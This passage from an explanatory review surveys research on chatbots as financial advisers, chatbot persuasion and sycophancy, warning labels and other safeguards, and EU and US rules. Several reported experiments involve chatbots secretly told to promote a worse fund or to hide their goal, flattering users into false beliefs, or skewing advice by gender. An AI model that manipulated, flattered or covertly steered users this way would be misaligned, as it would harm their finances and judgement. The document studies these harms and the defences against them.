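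Only about three in ten US adults have at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money, including 3% who have a great deal, according to Fortune (2026). About eight in ten have at least some confidence in financial advisers, yet only a third of those who sought guidance used one. People evidently choose an adviser based on cost and convenience as well as trust.

### What would happen to someone who followed the advice

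*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lifetime effects of a chatbot's ordinary advice. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances in their own words and to request advice on spending and investing. The requests were short, and only about a third of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from age 22. For each year, the software picked a request written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered the request, and a second model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The software then drew a random pay change, a possible job loss and a market return, and used the result as the starting point for the next year.

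A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and the average respondent held about 30% of their savings in shares. In the simulation, following GPT-5.2's advice every year brought nearly everyone into the stock market, with about 65% of their savings in shares, mostly through diversified funds. That percentage fell after about age 45, as standard economic theory recommends. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less than that.

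This comparison makes the chatbot's advice look more effective than it would be in practice, because the simulated people follow every recommendation for decades and real people don't. A good pamphlet might also do well on this test. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5–10 percentage points. They stress that they measured the effect of following advice, not of receiving it.

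The advice was weaker on details. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended that people cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income had fallen, even if they had savings to draw on. In 98% of cases, it told retirees to withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year, a common rule of thumb that leaves many with more unspent money than they need. The researchers' economic model could reproduce this advice only if it assumed that people value enjoyment next year 3.4% more than the same enjoyment now. Economists normally assume the opposite. These problems were smaller when the researchers wrote a detailed request with full financial information, but GPT-5.2 still did not recommend rebalancing, which means restoring the planned mix of investments after prices have changed.

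The advice also depended on who wrote the request. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with requests from one group at a time, keeping the pay changes, job losses and market returns the same.

| Requests written by | Wealth at 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women rather than men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Fewer shares |
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Fewer shares |
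| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Less saving |

To find out why women's requests led to less investment in stocks, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. In a single year's advice, the share of savings in diversified stock funds was 1.50 percentage points lower for women's requests labelled as a woman's than for men's requests labelled as a man's. About two thirds of this difference (0.96 points) came from what women wrote, and the rest (0.54 points) came from the label alone. Women mentioned debt and safe accounts more often, while men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies.

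A woman who dislikes risk may prefer the safer advice even if it leaves her with less wealth, because shares earn more on average but can fall sharply. This doesn't justify the effect of the label, because GPT-5.2 changed its advice based on gender rather than anything the person had said about risk. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports Choukhmane's view that the advice may reflect reasonable inferences about men and women or biases from the training data, and that ideally it would include the assumptions behind it.

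Each of these gaps is small compared with the random variation in the advice. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended share of savings in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), while the average gap between the recommendations for women's and men's requests was 2.9 points. But a consistent gap accumulates over a lifetime of questions, while random differences tend to cancel out.

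### Personal advice that ignores most of the person

A financial adviser should consider a client's age, income and plans as well as their attitude to risk. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether chatbots do this. They invented 1,000 clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, and had four OpenAI models choose a portfolio for each client from 20 products. They then built a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios, and checked which characteristics it relied on.

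For most of the models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income counted for very little. Suppose a 62-year-old who needs the money in three years and a 30-year-old saving for retirement both call themselves adventurous. A chatbot that relies mostly on that word would give them similar portfolios, although a market crash would harm the older client far more. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the test, gave more weight to other characteristics.

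Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is right for each client, but argue that no sound rule would depend almost entirely on one characteristic. Their argument is convincing when that characteristic has a weight of 88%, but less so at 57%, since attitude to risk should matter a great deal. Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified and, in the three GPT-5.4 models, made different clients' portfolios more alike.

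Giving a chatbot more information may therefore not be enough. BenefitsPRO's *ChatGPT to bring tailored financial guidance to the masses* (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was moving from generic recommendations to tailored ones. Users will benefit only if the model gives the extra information enough weight.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) were more critical of chatbots' financial advice than Choukhmane and colleagues. In *Biased echoes*, they asked three models to advise fictional investors and compared the suggested portfolios with a cheap fund that holds shares from around the world, as the University of St.Gallen describes in *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks*. They concluded that the models reinforce investment biases and make private investors' portfolios riskier. The university's explanation is that models can repeat, or even amplify, the biases of the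 people who wrote their training text.

The two studies can both be right because they used different baselines. A portfolio can be riskier than a world index fund and still be better than what most people hold, especially if they hold no shares. Choukhmane and colleagues also put all diversified stock funds into one category, so their simulation could not detect advice that favoured one country too heavily. They also used a newer model, though its successor, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

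*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on picking individual shares. Their answers contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information, but the models could beat the market with proper guidance and supervision.

### Whether chatbots change what investors do

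Experiments with people show that access to a chatbot can change investment choices even when nobody has told it to promote anything. *The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 374 participants and real money. LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* describes the design. Participants first chose between cash, an ordinary stock fund and a similar fund that applied environmental and social criteria, knowing only the names. They then reconsidered their choice using a chatbot (Gemini 2.0 Flash), a search engine or no aid.

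People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it than people with a search engine or no help. They also seemed to find investing less difficult and to feel more confident in their choices. The simulations could not measure this effect of default answers on a decision. The effect may benefit someone who avoided shares because they seemed complicated, but may not benefit someone who will soon need the money.

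The researchers had also induced certain beliefs in participants, and participants with the chatbot could get it to confirm those beliefs. Damm and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the chatbot is unbiased, because users can phrase their questions to get the answer they want.

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot can correct mistaken financial beliefs, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions from −100 to 100, without knowing that these were misconceptions, and explained why they found their top-rated one convincing. A version of GPT-4o then argued against it, using reasoning supplied by finance professors. In the first experiment, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement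 that people had also discussed with a chatbot. The change was still there ten days later.

The chatbot was instructed to persuade people, though toward the truth. A second experiment compared people who talked to it with people whose chatbot was told only to discuss the belief, and with two groups that had no chatbot.

| Group | Change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief grew by at least 5 points |
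|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | +0.8, not significant | 19.6% |
| Chatbot told to discuss the belief | +2.4, not significant | 27.6% |
| Chatbot told to correct the belief | −49.1 | 8.4% |

The chatbot without corrective instructions did not significantly change the average belief, but it left more people surer of their mistake. Some of the others probably became less sure, which would explain why the average hardly changed. GPT-4o's own answers were inconsistent. The researchers asked it about each of the ten misconceptions five times, and on average it agreed with several of them, so it may have endorsed some participants' mistakes. In Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Eric So also blames sycophancy.

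The experiment exaggerates how much the instruction mattered. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several messages, so its advantage may come partly from the longer exchange. The researchers also excluded 24% of the people assigned to the corrective chatbot, in part for writing too few relevant messages, but only 1% of those assigned to the other one. People who stay in a conversation may be more open to changing their minds. Still, a difference of about 50 points is too large for these problems to explain easily. The experiments measured stated beliefs and did not check whether participants later invested differently.

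A third experiment suggests that talking down to people makes correction less effective. Replies matched to a person's financial knowledge reduced belief by 54 points, while replies pitched well below it reduced belief by only 26.

### A fund that is worse in every outcome

It is usually hard to tell whether a chatbot has harmed an investor, because a risky fund that suits one person may not suit another. Experiments that steer people toward a riskier fund, such as the Google DeepMind study of manipulation, have this problem. Experiments can avoid it by using a dominated option, which leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative whatever the market does.

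Suppose two funds track the same index. Fund A charges 1 for each purchase and takes 3% of the final value. Fund B charges 3 for each purchase and takes 1% at the end. For each contribution, the investor gets:

payout = (contribution − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

| Contribution | Payout from fund A | Payout from fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59 × 0.97 = 57.23 | 57 × 0.99 = 56.43 | A |
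| 100 | 99 × 0.97 = 96.03 | 97 × 0.99 = 96.03 | Neither |
| 200 | 199 × 0.97 = 193.03 | 197 × 0.99 = 195.03 | B |

The table assumes that the index ends where it started. If the index doubles or halves, every payout does too, so the better fund stays the same. At a contribution of 60, fund B is therefore a mistake for everyone, whatever their tolerance for risk. The mistake is easy to make because 1% looks cheaper than 3%, but a flat fee matters more when the contribution is small.

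*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,700 people, some of whom played advisers or banks. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. Investors first decided how much to put into a fund, the same amount in each period, and then saw two providers to choose between. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first was better for contributions of up to 66 units, and the second for contributions of 67 or more.

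Some investors chose alone. Others exchanged messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two providers, picked at random, but these investors did not know that. A third group used the same chatbot but learned that their bank provided it and that the bank could earn a bonus depending on their choice. The rest consulted human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they had to promote.

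| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

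Telling people about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. But the warning left out which choice would earn the bank its bonus, so a suspicious investor could not tell which way to correct. The results are also imprecise enough that the warning could have kept up to about 9 in every 100 investors out of the worse fund. Naming the product the bank wanted to sell might work better.

The chatbot also had more influence than lay advisers in both directions. Its lead over professional advisers was smaller, and uncertain because only 200 investors consulted one. Investors sent about as many messages to humans as to the chatbot, usually just one. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and in the simplest analysis these ratings accounted for most of the chatbot's lead. GPT-5 mini may give higher ratings to its own style, but ratings from Claude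 Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

Investors who contributed larger amounts chose the better fund 87.7% of the time on their own, but less than half the time when a chatbot promoted the worse one. The researchers take this as a sign that financial knowledge may not protect people from biased advice, but many of these investors may have been relying on a shortcut rather than knowledge, and the chatbot could easily talk them out of it. Most people, whether they contributed larger or smaller amounts, picked the provider with the lower percentage fee. This happened to be right for large contributions, but among those who contributed smaller amounts, only 28.1% chose the better fund on their own, much worse than guessing.

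Participants also had little to lose. Given the experiment's fees and returns, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average. Someone investing their real savings might check the sums or at least ask a second source, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

The harm came from the instruction to promote the worse fund. Without it, GPT-5 mini picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 tests. But the researchers gave the model both fee schedules and the exact contribution. A customer who left out the contribution might get a worse answer.

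### Why money errors go unnoticed

Economists call financial advice a credence good because buyers often cannot judge its quality even after using it. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to claim her pension. The answer is calm and well organised, but it overlooks her spouse's poor health, which could reverse the conclusion. Suzy may never discover the omission, and because the answer reassured her, she never calls a planner.

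Fees are also hard to notice because a fund's statement doesn't show what a cheaper fund would have paid. Suppose two funds each earn 6% a year before fees, but the first charges nothing and the second charges 0.5% a year. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $57,400 in the first fund and $49,800 in the second. A saver in the second fund ends up with $7,600 less but still sees a balance that has almost quintupled.

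Losses that people notice are a poor measure of bad advice, because good investments can also lose value. Jain cites a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That is hard to reconcile with Gallup's poll, in which only 13 or 14% of adults had used AI for financial guidance in the past year. Jain thinks the survey understates the problem because it misses unnoticed losses, but it could also overstate it, because respondents may have blamed the chatbot for ordinary market falls.

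People's satisfaction with advice is also not much of a guide to its quality. In the experiment on fund fees, investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. They seem to have sensed some difference, but most who received bad advice were still fairly satisfied.

Financial advice can appeal to people because of how it is written, even when the adviser lacks expertise. Kapadia and colleagues showed 285 Americans financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Style affected people's judgments of the advice more consistently than labels naming its source did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label. A chatbot can write in that style whether or not its advice is good.

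### Better than what?

Without chatbots, most people would not realistically consult a careful, independent adviser. Only 14% of Generation Z and 21% of millennials had consulted a professional in the past year, according to Semafor's report on the Gallup poll. In Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026), Tim de Silva, who worked on the lifetime simulations, argues that AI advice is better than the methods many people use to decide, such as asking friends and family or doing a simple web search. The simulations support this only indirectly, because they compared the advice with people's current savings and investments, not with what friends or websites would have recommended.

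Human advisers also give bad advice. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar in which Indian life insurance agents working on commission recommended dominated products, meaning products that were worse than an available alternative. Juhani Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers may put their own money into the same costly products they recommend, so bad advice does not always come from greed. Replacing a sincere but mistaken adviser with a chatbot could help even if the chatbot also makes mistakes.

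People may also be more truthful with a chatbot. Zaino describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which people considered human advisers more competent than AI. But they were less willing to tell an adviser about their finances when frivolous spending had caused the problem than when a medical emergency had. If someone hides a credit card debt from an adviser, the advice won't account for it.

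The results of the fund experiment give a rough idea of how reliable a chatbot has to be. If the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund a fraction *q* of the time, the share of investors choosing it would be:

share choosing the better fund = 90.0% × *q* + 35.2% × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds the 63.7% who chose well without advice once *q* is above 52%. The chatbot has to be right more than 58% of the time to beat a lay adviser who is right equally often. Below that, its greater influence does more harm than good. GPT-5 mini's 99% on this problem is far above both thresholds. But few questions about money have such a clear answer, and people might follow a chatbot less if they saw it make mistakes.

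In the same calculation, a seller that controlled the chatbot and always promoted the worse fund would leave only about 35% of investors with the better one, far fewer than if they had asked nobody. Chatbots already name products that users did not ask about, which gives sellers an opportunity. GPT-5.2 mentioned products from the investment company Vanguard in 7% of its answers to Choukhmane and colleagues' respondents, fewer than 3% of whom had named any specific product. Vanguard's funds are a reasonable suggestion, but de Silva warns that developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products.

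## Which safeguards reduce the influence, and what the law requires

A warning can make people trust a chatbot less without reducing its influence on them, so trust ratings are weak evidence that a safeguard works. Experiments that measure what people believe or do after using the chatbot provide better evidence.

### Labels that tell people what they already know

The simplest safeguard is a label that identifies text as AI-generated. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI-written messages about policies, which were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human or left unlabelled. The messages moved readers' opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, their judgement of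 the message's accuracy or their intention to share it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second group saw the EU's "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and on a banner during it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

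| What people saw | Shift toward the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label by itself had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, and 97.8% recalled it afterwards. It probably had no effect because people already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. In every group, 98–99% knew this, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered one.

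Showing people the instructions halved the shift. These participants argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so the smaller shift wasn't simply due to people leaving early. The card revealed the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a campaign could misreport its instructions, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

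### Warnings about persuasion

A warning can work even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a lesson a few sentences long. It explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds.

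The first experiment, with 1,992 Americans, was about housing policy. The lesson reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined opinions with a choice between two charities. The second, with 1,216 people, covered 15 political topics, and the lesson reduced the effect by 3.2 points, a result just short of statistical significance. Among people who were also told which side the chatbot would take, the reduction was 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the lesson alone.

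Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The true figure may be lower, because the average reduction was about 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people who saw no warning. The two calculations differ because they give different weight to each experiment and topic. By either calculation, the warnings reduced persuasion less than they would have if people had simply stopped believing chatbots. They had no significant effect on trust in generative AI (−0.8 points out of 100).

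Warnings during a conversation can point to specific manipulative replies. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) labels these replies, highlights the wording responsible and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those with the interface moved 78% less toward that objective than those without it.

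Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype and found that they read short tags under the chatbot's messages but rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation. The final version dropped the panel. However, the chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. In daily use, an interface like this would also have to avoid flagging honest answers as manipulative.

People may not need to recognise manipulation to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested several kinds of warning with about 150 people. An alert at the moment of manipulation made people less likely to comply with the chatbot, but no more likely to flag manipulation or report having noticed it. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more manipulation but complied about as often as others. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in awareness.

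### Warnings about flattery

Sycophancy seems harder to counter. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw no banner above the conversation. Others saw one of three banners: a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

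The plain statement changed nothing that the researchers measured. The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The more severe warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by a statistically significant 0.11 SD. It also reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 SD, but this was not significant, and the true reduction could be as large as 0.20 SD or there could be none. The result for repairing the relationship is clearer, with an estimate of almost exactly zero, so these warnings are at best a weak remedy.

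One possible reason is that the warnings did not stop people feeling understood and validated. Another is that knowing a chatbot flatters people doesn't tell them which of its answers are flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) explores this with simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Some of them know the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic it is. They can detect a very sycophantic chatbot because its replies follow whatever they have just written. But they still become confident in false beliefs more often with a sycophantic chatbot than with one whose errors are unrelated to their opinions. Real people are less consistent than this, so the simulation shows only that a warning can fail even when people reason well.

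### Lower trust without better judgement

Warnings about health advice have a similar limitation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with cards that described specific risks, each with an example conversation. In an experiment with 500 Americans, average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how LLMs produce errors made no clear difference.

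The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, people who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards, while people who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions, which confidence does not guarantee.

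*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about behaviour. Its interface breaks a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims have no support and what the answer left out. This should help with omissions, which readers find hard to notice. In the experiment, 26 researchers edited AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations.

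The 26 researchers in the study trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they did not edit its text significantly more. Participants said the extra information cluttered the screen, and they had limited time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured editing by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the AI's version into the final one. This count measures how much people changed, not whether they corrected the right things, and a study this small could miss a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that people who doubt an answer may keep it if fixing it takes too much effort.

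A lesson about AI can make people worse at using correct advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. They adopted 52% of the wrong suggestions. The lesson did not significantly reduce this share, but it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

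### Why some warnings work and others don't

The successful warnings told people that someone might be using the chatbot to change their minds. Labels that identify a chatbot as AI and reminders that AI makes mistakes don't tell people this. People argue back when they think someone is trying to persuade them, as the participants who saw the chatbot's instructions did.

Knowing about a source of influence does not always protect people from it. In the experiment on fund fees, telling investors that their bank could profit from their choice made no detectable difference, and warnings about biased autocomplete also failed. The "Sponsored" label on e-books had at most a small effect. One explanation is that people in political experiments usually have an opinion to return to and can tell from the conversation which way the chatbot is pushing, while an investor who cannot calculate the fees has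 no such opinion. In a quarrel, the chatbot pushes people toward what they already believe, so they have to doubt themselves to resist it.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about chatbot bias. Its 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, tried to correct that belief. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI can be biased despite its developers' efforts. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A stronger version of this second warning added facts that linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

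| Message before the conversation | Reduction in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|
| General notice about bias | None detected |
| Training data favours the other party | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 28% |

Among people who saw no message, 34.4% gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest message. Those who read it also wrote more and argued more, and their trust in AI chatbots in general fell slightly.

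A developer could truthfully tell all its users that a model may have absorbed some bias, but that message had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. The warnings that worked told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. A real warning would have to name the same direction for everyone, which might make one party more sceptical and reassure the other. The experiment did not test this.

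The warnings also protected people from accurate information. A simple calculation shows when this cost outweighs the benefit. Suppose that a share *p* of a chatbot's answers mislead people, that a warning reduces the effect of those answers by a fraction *b*, and that it reduces the effect of accurate answers by a fraction *g*. If every answer moves people equally far, the warning improves their beliefs on balance only if:

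*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

If 10% of a chatbot's answers are misleading, a warning does more good than harm only if it reduces their influence more than nine times as much as it reduces the influence of the accurate ones. A warning that halves the influence of both does more harm than good unless most of the answers are misleading. These thresholds are only a rough guide because some errors matter more than others.

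People who distrust all chatbots can miss out on useful help. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made decisions more accurate on average despite its sycophancy. A disclosure shown only on chatbots instructed to persuade avoids most of this loss because it doesn't add to distrust of ordinary chatbots, but it also does nothing about a slant in ordinary chatbots' answers.

Safeguards that help people tell good answers from bad ones are more promising for default answers. Paying participants and giving them feedback helped them do this in Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles. Outside an experiment, though, nobody can give a voter immediate feedback on whether a summary of a tax proposal left out something important.

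### What developers do themselves

Developers can also change the answers so that users don't have to correct for them. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that a model was less sycophantic if it first turned the user's statement into a question, for example by changing "My sister overreacted" to "Did my sister overreact?" This improves the answer, but it would take an experiment with users to show whether it also changes what they do.

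The main companies test whether their models treat the two political sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and another model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and equally willing to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions with different political slants and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed signs of political bias.

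These tests can catch a model that argues fully for one side and half-heartedly for the other. They are less suited to the kind of slant Shu and colleagues found, because a request to summarise the Seattle General Strike has no opposing version to compare it with. OpenAI's figure also depends on what its grading model classifies as bias. The GPT-4o summaries of the strike were accurate and sounded neutral, so a grader could easily have passed them. Neither test measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

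AI companies' election policies mostly restrict what customers do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, banned political campaigning and lobbying. Such a rule can stop a campaign from building a persuasive chatbot if the company enforces it and the campaign doesn't switch to an open model. It doesn't cover a voter who asks an ordinary question. For those questions, companies train models to decline to pick a candidate or, as Google has done in many election searches, replace the AI summary with links. Replacing the summary removes the model's framing and any errors, but also the help that people wanted.

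Outside audits have found problems that don't appear in the companies' published scores, such as the Dutch chatbots that almost never recommended certain parties and the worse voting information in Spanish. Repeated audits can also show improvement, as States United's did for ChatGPT's election answers. Audits examine only the answers, so to measure how much a new model influences people, a developer would need to randomly assign readers to see either its default answers or another source, as Shu and colleagues did.

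### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since February 2, 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
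- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act is ambiguous about intent. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must mean to manipulate, but an unintended effect on behaviour is enough. The Act's introductory recitals add that the company need not have intended the harm. A system that learned a deceptive sales technique by trial and error might therefore break the ban.

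An ordinary answer with a slight lean almost certainly would not fall under the ban. The strike summaries used no deceptive technique, and such a small shift in opinion does not significantly harm anyone. Bad voting advice fits the ban poorly too. A Hungarian who followed ChatGPT's suggestion might have wasted a vote, but the recitals describe harm mainly in terms of health and financial interests. They also include harm that builds up over time, which might apply to someone who follows poor financial advice for years. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique.

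A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, even if they don't use a manipulative technique. But it still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, so it doesn't cover a small slant that affects millions of people equally.

### Disclosure and election rules in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act applies much more widely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that since August 2, 2026, it has obliged providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty applies even without intent or harm, so it covers chatbots that give only default answers. But nearly everyone in the experiment already knew they were interacting with an AI, and adding a disclosure did not reduce persuasion.

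Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers borrow from the EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such, name their sponsor, and explain how any targeting based on personal data works. A similar rule for chatbots would require a campaign to disclose the instructions it gave its chatbot. The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote, so it does not cover a chatbot's default, unsponsored answers. The chatbot rule would not cover them either, because there are no persuasive instructions behind them to disclose.

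Intent also matters in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election or how people vote. A campaign chatbot built to persuade voters fits that description, but a general-purpose one that voters happen to consult does not, even if it influences more of them.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to covering unintended influence. It requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable negative effects on elections and public debate. They must also pay for independent yearly audits. Regulators can therefore ask about Google's AI summaries without proving that anyone meant to slant them. However, the law does not limit how slanted a summary may be, and it leaves much of the choice of remedy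 to the company.

### Political bias rules in the United States

The main federal measure on political bias is an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also says that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into their contracts, and DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report that sellers would have to measure political bias.

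The order does not govern public chatbots, though a company may prefer to sell the government the same model it offers everyone else. Its ban on partisan judgements also depends on intent, so an unintended partisan lean would not violate it, although measuring bias could reveal one. A law requiring neutral answers from every chatbot would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and legislators would first have to define neutrality.

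Some states regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a user could reasonably mistake it for a human. It also requires regular reminders for users the operator knows are children. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this law and a New York bill on features unsafe for minors as part of a trend toward warning labels. In their experiment, a banner disclosing that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on adults, though children may respond differently.

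### Advertising and financial advice

Regulators usually don't have to prove intent under advertising law, because what matters is whether money changed hands and whether the message misleads. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Its endorsement guidelines call for clear disclosure of payments that people would not expect. EU consumer law bans paid placement in search results without clear disclosure. A shop whose chatbot secretly favours a sponsor therefore takes a legal risk in both the United States and the EU.

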